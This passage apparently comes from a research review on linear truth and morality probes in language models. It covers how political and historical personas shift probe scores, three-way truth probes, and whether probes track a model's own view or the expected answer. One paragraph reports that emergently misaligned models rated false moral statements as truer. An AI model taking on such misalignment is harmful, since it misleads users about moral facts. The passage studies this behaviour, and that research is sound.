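On ordinary items in Llama 3.1 8B, the truth probes were 94% to 99% accurate without a persona and the morality probes about 99%. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that the sparse-autoencoder truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative one. The contested items behaved very differently:

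| Contested items | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims liberals tend to endorse | 98% (whole hidden state), 75% (sparse autoencoder) | Well below 50% for all three probes |
| Factual claims conservatives tend to endorse | Lower than under the conservative persona | Higher, but many claims still on the "untrue" side |
| Actions liberals tend to endorse | Nearly all acceptable | Shifted towards "unacceptable" |
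| Actions conservatives tend to endorse | 3% to 21% | 67% to 97% |

The percentages are the median probabilities that a probe assigns to "true" or "acceptable", and the ranges in the last row cover the three kinds of probe.

Liberal and conservative items moved in opposite directions here, whereas a general effect of adding a prompt would move both the same way. Adding any prompt might still cause some shift, since Schouten and colleagues found that even irrelevant sentences before a claim can change a truth probe's output.

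Even without a persona, the probes leaned liberal. They classified most of the liberal claims as true, with medians of 86% for the whole hidden state and 68% for the sparse autoencoder. The model's own answers also leaned liberal.

Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the test in seven more models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, using the first and third kinds of probe. The gap between personas was near zero in early layers and appeared by about 40% to 50% depth. To test for significance, they swapped persona labels for whole topics at a time. This is sensible because the 30 or so claims about climate change are not 30 independent pieces of evidence. One significant difference, for the truth probe on conservative claims in Gemma 3 4B, was in the opposite direction from the one expected.

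### Did morality shift more than truth?

The results seem to hold on the conservative items. The median for every morality probe moved from well below 50% to well above it, a change of at least 46 percentage points, while many of the conservative factual claims never crossed 50%. The truth probes also shifted a long way on the liberal items, where the one that reads the whole hidden state fell from 98% to well below 50%.

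Percentage points are a poor unit for this comparison because they make large changes near 0% and 100% look small. The liberal persona raised the same truth probe's median on liberal claims from 86% to 98%, a rise of 12 points. In log-odds, the scale on which the probe is linear, that rise is as large as one from 50% to 89%. Two probes can also have different scales, so a fairer measure would divide each shift by the probe's average gap between ordinary positive and negative items, but the paper doesn't report such a measure.

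The factual claims and contested actions also differ in how settled their answers are. Some of the conservative factual claims have strong evidence against them, while few of the actions have a comparably settled answer. Llama 3.1 8B rarely denied climate change even when playing a conservative. The morality probe may therefore have shifted further because the model's answers about the actions were easier to change, not because models store moral judgments differently. Comparing factual claims and actions on which the persona changed the model's answers equally often would help separate the two explanations.

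### What the parallel shift leaves open

The paper doesn't report how similar the truth and morality directions are. The parallel shift doesn't establish that they are similar, or that either probe would work on the other's items, because two probes with directions at right angles would both shift if the persona changed the model's factual and moral judgments separately.

The same materials would allow a much better test. Researchers could follow each contested action with "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong." and score both verdicts with the truth probe under each persona. The label could be the persona's answer to "Is this wrong?", which Kozlowski and colleagues already collected for Llama 3.1 8B. If the truth probe scored the liberal's verdict higher under the liberal persona and the conservative's verdict higher under the conservative one, the factual direction would represent at least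 some contested moral judgment. If it scored the same verdict higher under both personas while the morality probe's scores shifted, the two probes would be tracking different things.

### What Darwin believed

For facts, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that adopting a viewpoint has a much smaller effect. It gave models 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. For each persona, it used 120 falsehoods that people of the era believed, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light waves, and 120 that the person would have rejected. All of these statements are false, so a truth probe should score both groups low, while a probe for what the character would say should separate them.

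A probe trained to separate the two groups was 95.2% accurate in Llama 3.3 70B, and its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth probe's. The low similarity alone is weak evidence of two separate signals, because FLEED's probes also had cosine similarities near zero and still worked on each other's statements. The truth probe's average scores are stronger evidence. Before any role-play, they were −1.10 for the falsehoods people believed and −0.97 for those they would have rejected, compared with +0.41 for statements that were accepted then and are true now.

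Telling the model to play the character had some effect. At layer 30, scores fell by 0.91 on average for the falsehoods the character would believe and by 1.88 for the others. The character's beliefs looked less false than the other falsehoods, but they still didn't look true.

These items contain few moral beliefs, if any. The instructions for writing them excluded subjective, unfalsifiable and debatable claims, which would rule out most moral ones. But they also called for social and philosophical assumptions that people have since abandoned, so a few items could be moral. The near-zero similarity is therefore a result about outdated facts and doesn't show that a character's moral beliefs are separate from the model's own moral judgments.

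The study uses moral statements in its experiments on emergent misalignment, but almost everyone agrees on which are true. Examples are "Torturing animals for entertainment is morally wrong" and the same sentence ending in "acceptable". On the study's scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), scores for false moral statements rose by 0.05 in the misaligned Llama 3.3 70B and by 0.18 in the misaligned Qwen 2.5 14B. Scores for false factual statements rose by 0.01 and 0.11, so misalignment affected the moral statements only slightly more than the factual ones.

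An appendix to the study may include a direct test of transfer from factual to moral claims. To check the labels on its generated pairs, which mix the two kinds of claim, the study used a truth probe from each model and reports an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99. If the probes were trained only on plain facts, they transferred almost perfectly to the mixed set. But the study doesn't break the scores down by category or make clear whether the probes were trained on facts or on the pairs themselves.

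Two differences could explain why the political personas had a larger effect than the historical ones. First, the historical falsehoods concern settled questions, and the political personas also left ordinary facts mostly unchanged. Second, the probes read different tokens. The role-play study used the end of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues used the last token before the reply, where the model may already be preparing to agree or disagree. When they compared directions for general concepts such as good–bad, the differences between personas were about half as large when averaged over the prompt as at that last token.

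### Claims that are neither true nor false

Some contested moral claims may have no truth value that a model could represent. A two-way probe would still label such a claim true or false, because it compares a single score with a threshold.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that probes need a third category besides true and false. They count a statement as true if the model's knowledge gives it enough support, as false if its denial has enough support, and as neither if both lack enough support. They say the third category could include contested claims and claims about things absent from the training data.

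Those two cases are quite different, as a simple example shows. Suppose a hidden state records support for a statement and support for its denial as separate numbers. A probe multiplies the first by 1.2 and the second by −0.8, adds them, and has a threshold of 0.2:

| Statement | Support | Support for denial | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fact | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | True |
| False fact | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | False |
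| Claim about an invented city | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| Contested moral claim | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | True |

The probe classifies ordinary facts perfectly, but its other two answers result only from the weights it happens to have. The denial of the contested claim has the same two numbers, so the probe would also classify the denial as true. Testing both sides of each contested claim would reveal this problem. That test wouldn't work for the contested actions that Kozlowski and colleagues studied, because owning a gun and choosing not to own one can both be acceptable.

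Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, drugs and word meanings. For a third category besides true and false, they used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Two-way probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even with a calibration method that allowed them to abstain. A three-way probe did much better. The study included no moral claims, and a statement about an unknown city is a poor substitute for a moral question that appears thousands of times in a model's training data with conflicting answers.

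How researchers label such statements can also change the direction. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then moved the invented statements into the "true" group and retrained the probe on the same hidden states. This changed 40.6% of the probe's judgments about word meanings, 12.2% of those about drugs and about 5% of those about cities. Doing the same with statements from well-known fiction changed fewer than 10% of judgments in every subject.

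Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since models are trained on plenty of fiction but never on the invented names. Moral disputes are familiar too, so labelling disputed moral claims as true or false might change a probe less than labelling the invented statements did. But this study also includes no moral statements, and Dies and colleagues leave disputed and opinion-based claims to future work.

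### Whose view do the probes track?

If a truth probe and a morality probe both shift when a model is prompted to play a conservative, both may be tracking what the current speaker would assert. Or they may be tracking the model's own view, which the prompt changes.

A simple experiment favours the first reading. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found one direction for factual answers and another for ethical ones in Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions with no earlier conversation. The researchers then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. Wrong answers now scored higher than right ones along both directions, although the game gave no new evidence about facts such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the directions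 may have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which would also fit the poor results of FLEED's probes when a user expects falsehoods.

The ambiguity comes from the training data. Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that if a probe is trained only where the true answer is also the expected one, we can't tell which of the two it detects. Kozlowski and colleagues trained all their probes this way.

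To address this for facts, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled by whether they were actually true. The new direction stayed mostly stable on general science questions during long conversations, but it still reversed on questions about the conversation's subject, for example after a role-play in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth as the speaker changed. That looks much more like following a role than repeatedly changing a belief. Lampinen and colleagues did not build a similarly robust direction for ethics.

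The historical personas count against the simplest version of the first reading, because the truth probe mostly still scored a character's false beliefs as false. A mixed account fits both sets of results better, with probe scores following the speaker's views on open questions and much less on settled ones. A persona would then have the most influence on contested moral questions. A model may also have no view on these questions apart from that of the character it is playing, including its default assistant.

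To separate the two readings for morality, researchers would need to train a probe on uncontested verdicts under both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, labelling each verdict under both by whether it fits the action. They could then apply the probe to verdicts on the contested actions under each political persona. If the large shift on conservative actions mostly disappeared, the original morality probe was probably tracking the expected answer. If the shift remained, it would be harder to dismiss as the model preparing its reply, though the chakra result suggests that even this kind of probe's output can change with the role the model adopts.
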